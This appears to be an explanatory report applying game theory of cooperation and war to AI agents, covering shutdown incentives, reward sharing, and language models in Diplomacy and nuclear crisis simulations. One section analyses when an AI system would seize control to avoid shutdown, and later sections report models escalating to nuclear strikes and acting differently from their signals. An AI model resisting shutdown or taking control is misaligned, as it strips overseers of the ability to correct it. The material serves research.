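Tewolde and colleagues also varied the probability of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9, and under repetition it made no difference. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3. The threat of permanent retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation at any probability above 0.5. All the values they tried lie above that threshold, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory. A test like Dal Bó's, with values on both sides of the threshold, would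 better show whether language models respond to the future. Under reputation, cooperation rose as another round became less likely, which the theory does not explain.

Contracts and mediators can make cooperation work even when players don't care about the future. With the same payoffs, suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. A player who exploits a cooperator then gets 1 instead of 3, and a player who cooperates against a defector gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does, even in a single round. A mediator can achieve something similar if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it and defects for a player who delegates alone. But someone has to enforce the payments or carry out the mediator's plan, and rival governments often have no one who can.

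A long horizon can also make agents better at beating each other. *A far-sighted approach to machine learning* (Zewe, 2022) describes FURTHER, a system developed at MIT and elsewhere whose agents maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Each agent infers how the others are learning and acts to influence their long-run behaviour. FURTHER agents won more often than agents trained with other methods in simulated sumo wrestling and in simulated battles between two teams of 25. In contests like these, where one side's win is the other's loss, a longer view gives an agent no reason to cooperate with its opponent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, though, because FURTHER also models how its opponents learn.

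### Why wars happen when both sides would prefer a deal

The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out bargaining, which is part of most disputes between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war. More generally, suppose one side would win with probability p, and war would cost it c₁ and the other side c₂, as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer a settlement to war if the first side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Since both costs are positive, such a settlement always exists.

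The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. States can share even a prize that seems indivisible by adding side payments, linking it to other issues or taking turns. Even so, two obstacles can stop rational states from reaching a deal.

One is private information. If each side in the example is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. The sides could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Fearon gives the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its army was, and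 revealing the plan of attack would have ruined the plan. A war of this kind can break out between states that care only about today.

The other obstacle is that states may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't keep the peace between them, because the victim would be dead. The folk theorem relies on that threat, so it doesn't help here, however much the gunslingers care about the future.

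States face a version of this problem when attacking first brings a large advantage. In the $100 example, if the side that struck first had a 75% chance of winning, a surprise attack would be worth $55 to either side. A settlement would have to give each side at least $55 to prevent an attack, but there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common, since even the leaders of July 1914, who believed strongly in striking first, had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

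### How a shift in power turns patience into a motive for war

Suppose sides A and B must divide a prize of 100 today and another of 100 tomorrow. A would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 tomorrow. War reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the winner of a war today keeps both prizes.

If A weighs the two days equally, war today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A. It is worth 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to B. Peace leaves the full 200 to divide, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 160 and B 40. Under that deal, B would hand over all of today's prize and 60 of tomorrow's.

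But B won't keep its promise. Tomorrow B could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it won't settle for less, and A can count on at most 40 of tomorrow's prize. Even if B gives up everything today, A can expect at most 100 + 40 = 140 from peace. War is worth 150 to A, so A attacks.

Now let A weight tomorrow by γ. War today is worth 70 + 80γ, and the best credible peace is worth 100 + 40γ.

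| A's weight on tomorrow (γ) | War today | Best credible peace | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | settle |
| 0.5 | 110 | 120 | settle |
| 0.75 | 130 | 130 | either |
| 1 | 150 | 140 | fight |

A settles if its weight on tomorrow, γ, is below 0.75 and fights if it is above. A fights because it cares about tomorrow, when it will be weak, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma impatience destroyed cooperation. An outside guarantor that could make B hand over 60 tomorrow would prevent the war without changing either side's objective. A smaller shift in power would also prevent it, because A would settle even at γ = 1 if its chance of winning tomorrow were above 0.4.

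*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this breakdown. Peace fails if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, B can secure 30 by fighting today and 60 by fighting tomorrow, a gain of 30, while peace saves only 20. A shift in power that would cause war if it happened suddenly can therefore be harmless if it happens slowly.

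Smaller shifts in power can cause war when the dispute has no end. In a version that Powell analyses, the states divide a prize in every period forever, power shifts once, and war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize from then on. Suppose war destroys a tenth, and a declining state's chance of winning will fall permanently from 80% to 60%. The state fights now if its discount factor is above about 0.78. If it is patient enough, it will fight to avoid any permanent fall of more than about 11 percentage points.

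Concessions can shift power. On the river, a district that gives up a few fields loses little of its ability to resist further demands, but one that gives up the only site for a dam may lose most of it. Fearon found earlier that if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states keep bargaining and never fight. Powell shows that this result depends on the balance changing smoothly. If gaining a mountain pass or a river crossing makes one side's chances of winning jump, and that side demands it, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states in this model.

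Wars over shifting power may have been common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. However, *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that which disputes end in war is partly a matter of chance. The examples above avoid this difficulty by assuming that both sides know all the probabilities. A real government has to guess how strong its rival will be in ten years, and the more patient it is, the more it relies on that guess.

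### Fighting on for total victory

The political scientist Dan Reiter applied the same idea to peace settlements in *How Wars End* (2009). He argued that a side that doubts its enemy will keep to a settlement may fight on for total victory, because an enemy it has conquered or whose government it has replaced cannot break the agreement. One of his cases is Britain in 1940, which refused to negotiate with Germany even though the war was going badly.

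In the example, A's attack makes sense only because the winner keeps both prizes. A war over today's prize alone would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A. Tomorrow's bargain would add at most 40, for a total of at most 110, less than the 140 A could get peacefully. Total victory is worth more because A no longer needs to trust B.

Doubts about whether a settlement would hold may help explain why some wars last so long. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, according to figures from Fearon that Powell cites. After several years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength, so ignorance of it is unlikely to be why they keep fighting. Doubts about a settlement, however, can persist for as long as the war does.

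But those doubts exist in most wars, because sovereign states can rarely bind themselves, and many wars still end in a limited settlement, so something else must explain why others don't. If A's chance of winning today were 0.7 instead of 0.8, war would be worth 130 and A would settle for 140, even though B's promises would be no more reliable. Reiter does consider the costs of fighting on and the prospects of winning, but the more these decide the outcome, the less the doubts explain by themselves.

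Powell points out that a state may also seek total victory because deterring a threat forever is expensive, even if deterrence would work. Suppose deterrence costs 4 a year and a war that removes the threat has an expected cost of 30. At γ = 0.5, deterring forever costs 8, so the state deters. At γ = 0.9, it costs 40, so the state fights. A historian who sees a patient state fighting for total victory can't tell from that alone whether it distrusted its enemy's promises or wanted to stop paying for its defences.

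### When would an AI system resist shutdown?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a powerful AI system that people can switch off. The system earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. At each step, people shut it down with a fixed probability p, after which it earns nothing. The system can permanently remove the risk of shutdown by taking control at the start, but it then loses that step's reward and a one-off amount C.

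If the system cooperates, it has to survive each step to earn the next reward, so its return is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it takes control, its return is γ/(1 − γ) − C. It therefore confronts people when C is below

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | System confronts if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | never, even at no cost |

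The most patient system will give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk, while the least patient accepts a 50% risk rather than lose the current step's reward by taking control. If confrontation sacrifices only that step's reward, the threshold is γ = (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is 0.91 for a 1% risk. As Saklakov acknowledges, a very short-sighted system may be safer in this respect but of little use for long tasks.

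These thresholds assume that taking control always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead leads to immediate shutdown, a system with γ = 0.99, a 1% shutdown risk and no other penalty for confronting will confront only if its chance of success is above about 51%. At γ = 0.999, the threshold drops to about 9%. Uncertainty about success therefore restrains a patient system, but less so as its patience increases.

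The shutdown risk is also fixed, so the system can't lower it by behaving well, and the two sides can't bargain. In a second part of the paper, people can respond. Saklakov argues that no stable peace exists there if the system loses nothing by confronting people, because they would anticipate the confrontation and shut the system down first. This resembles the gunslingers' problem, in which neither side can credibly promise not to strike.

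Saklakov represents an aligned system, one whose objective respects human interests, by making C extremely large. The conclusion that such a system never confronts people follows from that assumption, and the model gives no guidance on how to build one. The model does show how much an agent's incentive to confront people depends on its reward stopping at shutdown, as the mediator's pay stops at settlement. An agent whose objective is a productive river basin loses nothing by being switched off if it expects people to look after the basin equally well. If it expects them to do worse, it has a reason to resist, and that reason is stronger the more patient the agent is.

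## Does it matter whose outcomes an agent counts?

Patience and the threat of retaliation can make a selfish agent cooperate, but designers can also change what the agent counts as a gain. An agent that gives enough weight to the other side's payoff will cooperate even in a single round, without any threat. If the weight is negative, the agent may refuse deals that would benefit both sides, no matter how long the two will keep meeting.

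### Adding the other player's payoff

Suppose the two river districts play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each agent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Against a cooperator, the agent gains 2 by defecting and the other district loses 3. The agent therefore cooperates if 3w is greater than 2, or w is above 2/3. Against a defector, the agent gains 1 by defecting and the other district loses 4, so the agent cooperates if w is above 1/4. The table gives the agent's weighted score for each choice.

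| Weight w | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 / 5 | −5 / 0 | defect |
| 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | defect |
| 0.5 | 4.5 / 5 | 2.5 / 1.5 | the opposite of the other's move |
| 1 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 | cooperate |

Defection still dominates when the weight is below 1/4, and cooperation dominates when it is above 2/3. In between, each agent's best reply is the opposite of the other's move, so there are two equilibria in which one district cooperates and the other exploits it. Their combined payoff is then 5, compared with 2 when both defect, but the exploiting district gets all of it. The agents also have to coordinate on which of them cooperates, and if each expects the other to, both defect.

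The size of this middle range depends on the payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and cooperating always raises the other player's by 3. Whatever the other player does, an agent in that game cooperates if w is above 1/3 and defects if it is below, so there is no middle range.

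*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the same scale for learning agents and assumes that an agent gives every other agent the same weight. A government with allies and rivals would need a separate weight for each.

### When only the lead counts

At w = −1, an agent's score is its own payoff minus the other's. The two agents' scores always sum to zero, so the game is zero-sum. Mutual cooperation scores 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual defection scores 1 − 1 = 0. If mutual defection ruined the river and left each district with −100, it would still score 0, so neither agent has any reason to avoid ruin that they share equally.

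Patience doesn't help these agents cooperate. If they always cooperate, each scores 0 in every round. An agent that defects scores 5 in that round, and if it keeps defecting it never scores below 0 afterwards. At any discount factor, it does better than if it had always cooperated, because the other agent can't take the 5 back.

For weights between −1 and 1/4, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation if

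γ ≥ (2 − 3w)/(4 − w)

This gives the earlier threshold of 0.5 for selfish agents. The threshold rises to 0.78 at w = −0.5 and approaches 1 as w approaches −1. A slightly spiteful agent can still cooperate, but it must be more patient than a selfish one.

Above w = 1/4, the threat of permanent defection is no longer believable, because an agent would rather cooperate with a defector than defect alongside it. At w = 0.5, the agents can instead punish a defection by switching permanently to the equilibrium in which the offender cooperates and the other agent defects. The offender's score then falls from 4.5 to 2.5 a round, which is enough to deter defection if γ is at least 0.2.

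### One-sided concern and shared rewards

If one district's agent has w = 1 and the other has w = 0, the first cooperates and the second defects. The caring agent's district gets 0 and the selfish agent's district gets 5. The people the caring agent represents may disagree with its decision, but cooperating is the right choice by its own objective because the combined payoff of 5 is higher than the 2 from mutual defection.

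*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies a milder version of this problem. In its model, software agents decide when to run household appliances, and electricity costs more when everyone uses it at once. Some agents receive an extra reward for cooperating when both their own costs and the group's are below average. Households could adopt these agents without putting themselves at a structural disadvantage, but under some conditions households without them gained more.

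Selfish agents can also act as if they cared about each other if they hold a stake in each other's rewards. Willis and colleagues propose a contract in which each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two players, this has the same effect as giving the other player's reward a weight of w = (1 − s)/s. In the river example, each district would have to give up more than 40% of its payoff to make cooperating the better response to a cooperator. At exactly 40%, a district facing a cooperator is indifferent, because it gets 3 by cooperating and 0.6 × 5 = 3 by defecting.

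Such a contract needs a common currency and someone to enforce the transfers, but nobody has to specify which actions count as defection. It also works when everyone knows which round is the last, because cooperation is already the better choice in that round, so the known end gives agents no reason to defect earlier.

Who receives the transfers can also matter. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which each player's cooperation helps only the next player in a circle. If the players share with everyone equally, each must give up 40% of its reward to make cooperation worthwhile. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation helps it, each needs to give up only 25%.

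Intermediate amounts of sharing can also produce partial cooperation. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), which extends the measure to dilemmas played out over time, includes a game in which players choose how much to contribute. Without sharing, they do best by contributing nothing. With some sharing, they contribute part of what they could, and they contribute everything only with more sharing.

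### Pong with nine different rewards

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) tested this kind of change on two learning agents. The agents played Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. Each agent had its own neural network and learned from the screen image and its reward.

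An agent always received −1 for conceding a point, and only the reward for scoring varied, from +1 to −1. We can read this as putting a weight w on the other player's outcome. Suppose a player's own outcome is −1 when it concedes and 0 when it scores. An agent that scores then receives −w, because the other player has conceded. A scoring reward of +1 therefore corresponds to w = −1, and a scoring reward of −1 to w = 1.

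After training, the agents played ten games at each setting. The researchers counted how often the paddles hit the ball before someone scored, how often the ball bounced off a wall for each paddle hit, and how many frames passed before the scorer served again.

| Reward for scoring | Equivalent w | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
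| +1 | −1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | −0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The objectives at the two ends of the table produced clearly different play. The competitive agents served quickly and hit angled shots that bounced off the walls. The cooperative agents passed the ball straight across the screen, sometimes from the upper edge, where they could keep a rally going indefinitely.

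The team's own figures for rally length don't support the claim, made by team members in Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, that behaviour changed smoothly between these extremes. Rallies got shorter as the reward for scoring fell from 0.5 to 0, then lengthened slightly, then jumped from about 6 hits to about 410. The rally lengths behind the last two averages have standard deviations above 500, because the agents found the endless rally only some of the time.

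The rewards differed in overall size as well as in sign, which could have affected how well the agents learned. In the peer-reviewed version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) scaled the rewards so that the learning signal was equally strong at every setting, and rally length still rose abruptly.

The later paper also explains why a gradual change in the objective need not produce a gradual change in play. If scoring carries any penalty, two perfect players should keep the ball in play forever. But an agent that expects the rally to end soon anyway may do better by trying to score, since the penalty for scoring is smaller than the penalty for conceding. When the two penalties are closer in size, agents have less reason to score and are more likely to learn to keep the rally going.

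Agents whose reward for scoring was zero or negative also learned not to serve. A new rally could bring them only losses or nothing, so not playing was the best way to meet the objective. Random moves restarted the game after about 400 frames on average, and the researchers saw long rallies only because of these restarts.

The experiment gives unusually good evidence that whose losses an agent counts can change its behaviour, because the game, the learning method and the penalty for conceding stayed the same. The ten games at each setting show how much play between trained agents varied, but not how much the results would vary with newly trained pairs.

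### Diplomacy without a winner

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players represent early 20th-century European powers. They negotiate, move military units and try to capture locations called supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins, so one player's success must come at the others' expense.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring of the board game Diplomacy. Each winter, a player receives one point for every supply centre it controls beyond its number of military units. A player with six centres and four units gets two points, and would get six if it disbanded them all. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to maximise its own points.

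The players remain selfish under these rules, but another player's success no longer counts as a loss, much as if w had moved from −1 to 0. All seven can do well by disarming, although a country without an army is easy to invade.

Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarmament can be an equilibrium in a simplified version of the game with six or more players. Everyone disarms in an agreed year, and the others seize the centres of any player who breaks the plan. Disarming earlier gives everyone more points. The proof has an exception when the agreed year is two years before the game ends, because the others may then have too little time to retaliate.

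The researchers gave the full game to language models of the time, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Each model played five games of ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. The models captured centres from each other much less often than in standard Diplomacy. GPT-4 did best when it played against copies of itself, as measured by a welfare function that multiplies the players' scores. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players that chose their moves at random.

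These peaceful results depended on no player exploiting the others. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that first played like GPT-4. It switched to a program trained for standard Diplomacy and began seizing centres once three years had passed or the other players had ten or fewer units in total. It went back to disarming and collected points when it held more than ten centres or two years remained.

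Even a single exploiter gained from attacking. The language models kept disarming beside openly aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a joint defence and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the attacker. They had reached the cooperative outcome without the retaliation that would have protected it. When there were two exploiters, each gained less because they had to share the conquered territory.

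The comparison with standard Diplomacy doesn't isolate the effect of relative scoring, because the new rules also deduct a point a year for every military unit and set a known final year. These models are also now three years old, so their gullibility is weak evidence of how current models would respond to an exploiter.

### Language models with a shared energy budget

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) changed only the goal in the prompt. They ran a simulation in which five language models needed energy to stay active. Each model used energy for every piece of text it generated, and larger models used more. A model could earn 200, 500 or 800 units by correctly answering an easy, medium or hard question. If several models answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. A model that ran out of energy stopped until another donated some.

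The prompt told each model to maximise its own energy in one condition (w = 0) and the total energy of all the agents in the other (w = 1). In both conditions, the prompt also presented survival as the primary motivation. Each simulation lasted 30 rounds and was repeated with five random seeds.

With the selfish goal, no model donated in the main experiment. The table shows what changed with the shared goal.

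| Model | Actions spent donating, shared goal | Rounds active: own / shared goal | Energy earned per unit spent: own / shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 29% | 30.0 / 23.8 | 1.39 / 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3% | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1.13 / 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9% | 30.0 / 28.8 | 1.42 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 14.0 / 19.2 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 5.2 / 10.4 | 0.38 / 0.36 |

Almost all the donations went to the two larger models, which ran out of energy in every run. Gemma, which donated the most, ran out at least once in two of the five runs with the shared goal, but never with the selfish goal. Models with the selfish goal also donated in at most 1% of their actions when the researchers removed discussion between models, removed memory of earlier rounds or halved the number of questions. Gemma kept donating under the shared goal in all these variants.

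The donations may have been a poor way to pursue the shared goal. The two larger models earned back less than half of the energy they spent, so on average, reviving them reduced the total that everyone was supposed to maximise. Hansen and colleagues interpret the donations as an attempt to preserve the group's capacity to earn. If so, the models misjudged that capacity. It is clearer that the prompt changed whom the models tried to help than that it increased the total.

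When every model used the same amount of energy for each piece of text, none ran out and none donated in either condition. The models therefore seem to have donated mainly to keep each other active rather than to spread energy more evenly.

The shared goal had a less consistent effect on which questions the models chose. In the main experiment, hard questions made up 38.1% of attempts with the selfish goal and 36.1% with the shared one. In the five other versions, the proportion was higher with the shared goal, by 1.7 to 9.5 percentage points. Across all versions, the three smaller models tried more hard questions with the shared goal, while the two larger ones tried fewer.

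In one version, a model could spend 10 units and its turn to sabotage a question so that nobody could earn from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only with the selfish goal. Hansen and colleagues call that condition competitive, but a model that maximises its own energy gains nothing directly from another's loss. The researchers didn't test a goal of finishing ahead of the others (w = −1), which would have given the models a much stronger reason to sabotage.

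The models were sometimes selfish in subtler ways. When given the selfish goal, they more often advised several others to attempt the same question, which would have split the reward among them. They also sometimes asked for donations.

The results come from five small models and five seeds, and many of the averages vary widely between runs. Each model appeared only once in the group, so we can't separate the effect of its size from its other characteristics. The contrast in donations is more convincing than the differences in question choice because it is large and recurs across several versions of the experiment. Larger models or a differently worded prompt might produce other results.

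### Shared rewards can hide who earned what

Rewarding every member for the whole team's results can make learning harder, even when the team's success is what matters. In one set of simulations, teams of predators hunted teams of prey, with selfish, egalitarian or altruistic rewards within each team. The rewards were weighted so that their sum didn't depend on the scheme.

Selfish rewards worked best for both predators and prey. Predator teams earned about 100% more with selfish rewards than with egalitarian ones, and over 400% more than with altruistic ones. Prey earned around 40% more with selfish rewards than with egalitarian ones, and around 100% more than with altruistic ones. The pattern was similar whether the members of a team were alike or different.

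Part of the explanation is probably the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared result. Suppose ten agents each choose between a useful action that earns 1 and a useless one that earns 0. An agent that receives only its own reward can tell the two apart after trying each once. If it receives the team's total instead, its reward also includes what the other nine earn. When those nine choose at random, their combined earnings have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger than the difference of 1 that the agent is trying to detect.

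The agent would need to try each action about 18 times for the difference to be twice its standard error, or about 198 times in a team of 100. The useful action still ranks first under the objective, but the agent takes much longer to find that out.

One remedy is COMA, a training method that *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) describes and builds on. During training, a network called the critic estimates the team's return from the full situation and every agent's actions. COMA compares the estimate for the action an agent took with the average estimate over the actions it might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

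Suppose the other nine agents earn 6 in some round. The critic then estimates a total of 7 if the tenth agent takes the useful action and 6 if it doesn't. If the agent chooses each half the time, the average is 6.5, so the useful action gets a credit of 0.5. If the others had earned only 3, the estimates would be 4 and 3, and the credit would still be 0.5. The comparison removes the variation that the others cause, provided the critic's estimates are accurate. The agents need the critic only during training.

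The predator–prey result doesn't mean that selfish rewards are better in general. Predators on the same team already want much the same thing, so a selfish predator may help its teammates without counting their rewards. Where agents' interests conflict more, shared rewards can help more. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) found that, among populations whose members all had the same preferences, altruistic ones earned the highest collective returns in a harvesting game but divided them less equally than most.

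Solving the credit problem doesn't remove this inequality, because an agent that maximises the total ignores how that total is divided, even if one member gets everything. Ivanov and colleagues describe a self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely because letting others pass lowers the average arrival time. Its passengers would prefer a car that gave some extra weight to their own journey.

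BAROCCO trains separate estimates of an agent's own return and the group's, then combines them when the agent chooses an action, so it can use COMA for the group's part while keeping some selfish motivation. In experiments, fully social agents sometimes concentrated all the rewards in one agent, while agents that gave some weight to their own return did not give up their rewards in this way. In some cases, the less social agents also earned more in total.

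## What do language models do in simulated crises when their goals change?

A language model can play a government in a simulated crisis. It reads a description of the situation, decides what its state does, sees what the other side did and decides again. Researchers can change the state's goal while keeping its weapons, rival and history the same, which is impossible with a real crisis. Few have done this so far, and most of the evidence comes from studies that varied something else.

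### A border dispute with and without a set goal

In War on the Rocks, Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a wargame they ran with language models. The models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states whose old border dispute had become a military crisis. At first, both sides set their own aims, and there were nuclear demonstrations but no war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use. The sides avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned into a nuclear war.

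Red's new goal led to war, although a stronger arsenal had not. League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation in these games depends on the objectives the game sets rather than on the model's disposition, but they add that three tests with a few runs each can't establish this. If each test had only one run, chance alone could easily produce the pattern. If every run had a one-in-three chance of turning nuclear, whatever Red's goal, the chance of two peaceful runs followed by a nuclear one would be 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15%.

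More runs of the same tests would not show which feature of Red's goal mattered, because the goal was one-sided, possible to complete, and fixed in advance all at once. A fixed goal kept Red from lowering its aims when pursuing them became dangerous, as players who choose their own aims can do. A fixed goal of another kind, such as keeping the border quiet for twenty years, might have made the crisis calmer.

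The peaceful runs surprised League and Dawson because earlier studies had led them to expect escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of those models escalated, with sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

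### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported a far more violent set of games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had larger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

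On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, and then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Hidden values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
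| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | pull back from forward outposts |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | all forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| Non-nuclear pressure and war | 11 | 3 to 100 | sanctions, border raids, full-scale assault |
| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | target major cities and demand surrender (850) |
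| Full-scale nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | attack the capital and population centres |

The side whose action had the higher value generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A lead of five points ended the game. Every action at the nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. The other side saw the resulting action but did not learn that it was an accident.

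Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won: open-ended / deadline | Average action value: open-ended / deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 / 6 of 8 | 78 / 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 / 2 of 6 | 187 / 198 |
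| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 / 3 of 8 | 183 / 180 |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior by far the most. Payne recorded the highest action GPT-5.2 reached in each game, and the median of these peaks rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 signaled restraint and usually followed through, and its rivals learned that they could escalate further without much risk. Claude's actions also matched its signals 84% of the time at the low levels of the escalation ladder, but at the middle levels it went further than it had signaled in 70% of cases.

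When there was a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents were wrong to rely on its reputation for restraint. In one game, two states competed for mining rights, all of which would go to the state that held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Knowing that the round was the last removed its reason to wait, much as it removes players' reason to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

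No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. In a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that the models would reduce the level of violence but never concede, even though he had reminded them how devastating a nuclear war would be.

### What the models were playing for

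Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so the games with and without deadlines also differed in what was at stake. The open-ended games were about the loyalty of allies or a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline games included the race for minerals, a standoff over a vital territory, a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. In the last of these, Payne told each side in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A model might escalate after reading that even with unlimited time.

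Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He argues that the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across different scenarios. But in the expected-attack scenario, which had a deadline of turn 15, GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war on turn 5 and Gemini on turn 4. The wording of the threat seems to explain those cases better than the deadline.

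A fairer comparison would use the same scenario with and without a deadline. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier expected-attack rounds that did not enforce the deadline. This supports his interpretation, but he gives no figures for those rounds and does not list the scenario among his open-ended games.

The prompts matter just as much in explaining why nobody made a concession. Payne assumed that each state would pursue its own security and notes that the code does not state this aim explicitly. But the scenario texts left little doubt about what counted as failure. Backing down would look weak and drive allies away in the alliance scenario, and would invite challenges around the world in the scenario about a declining power. In every game, one side also had the role of aggressor and the task of pressing for advantage.

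The rules also prevented a compromise from counting as a success for both sides. A state that made a concession would lose territory unless its rival backed down at least as far, and every game produced a winner. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings, and one of them still finished about half a point behind. Judged by a maintenance goal such as "no nuclear weapon is used", this was one of the best games in the tournament, but Payne's scoring treated it as a narrow win for one side. The same scoring produced GPT-5.2's win rate of 0% in the other open-ended games.

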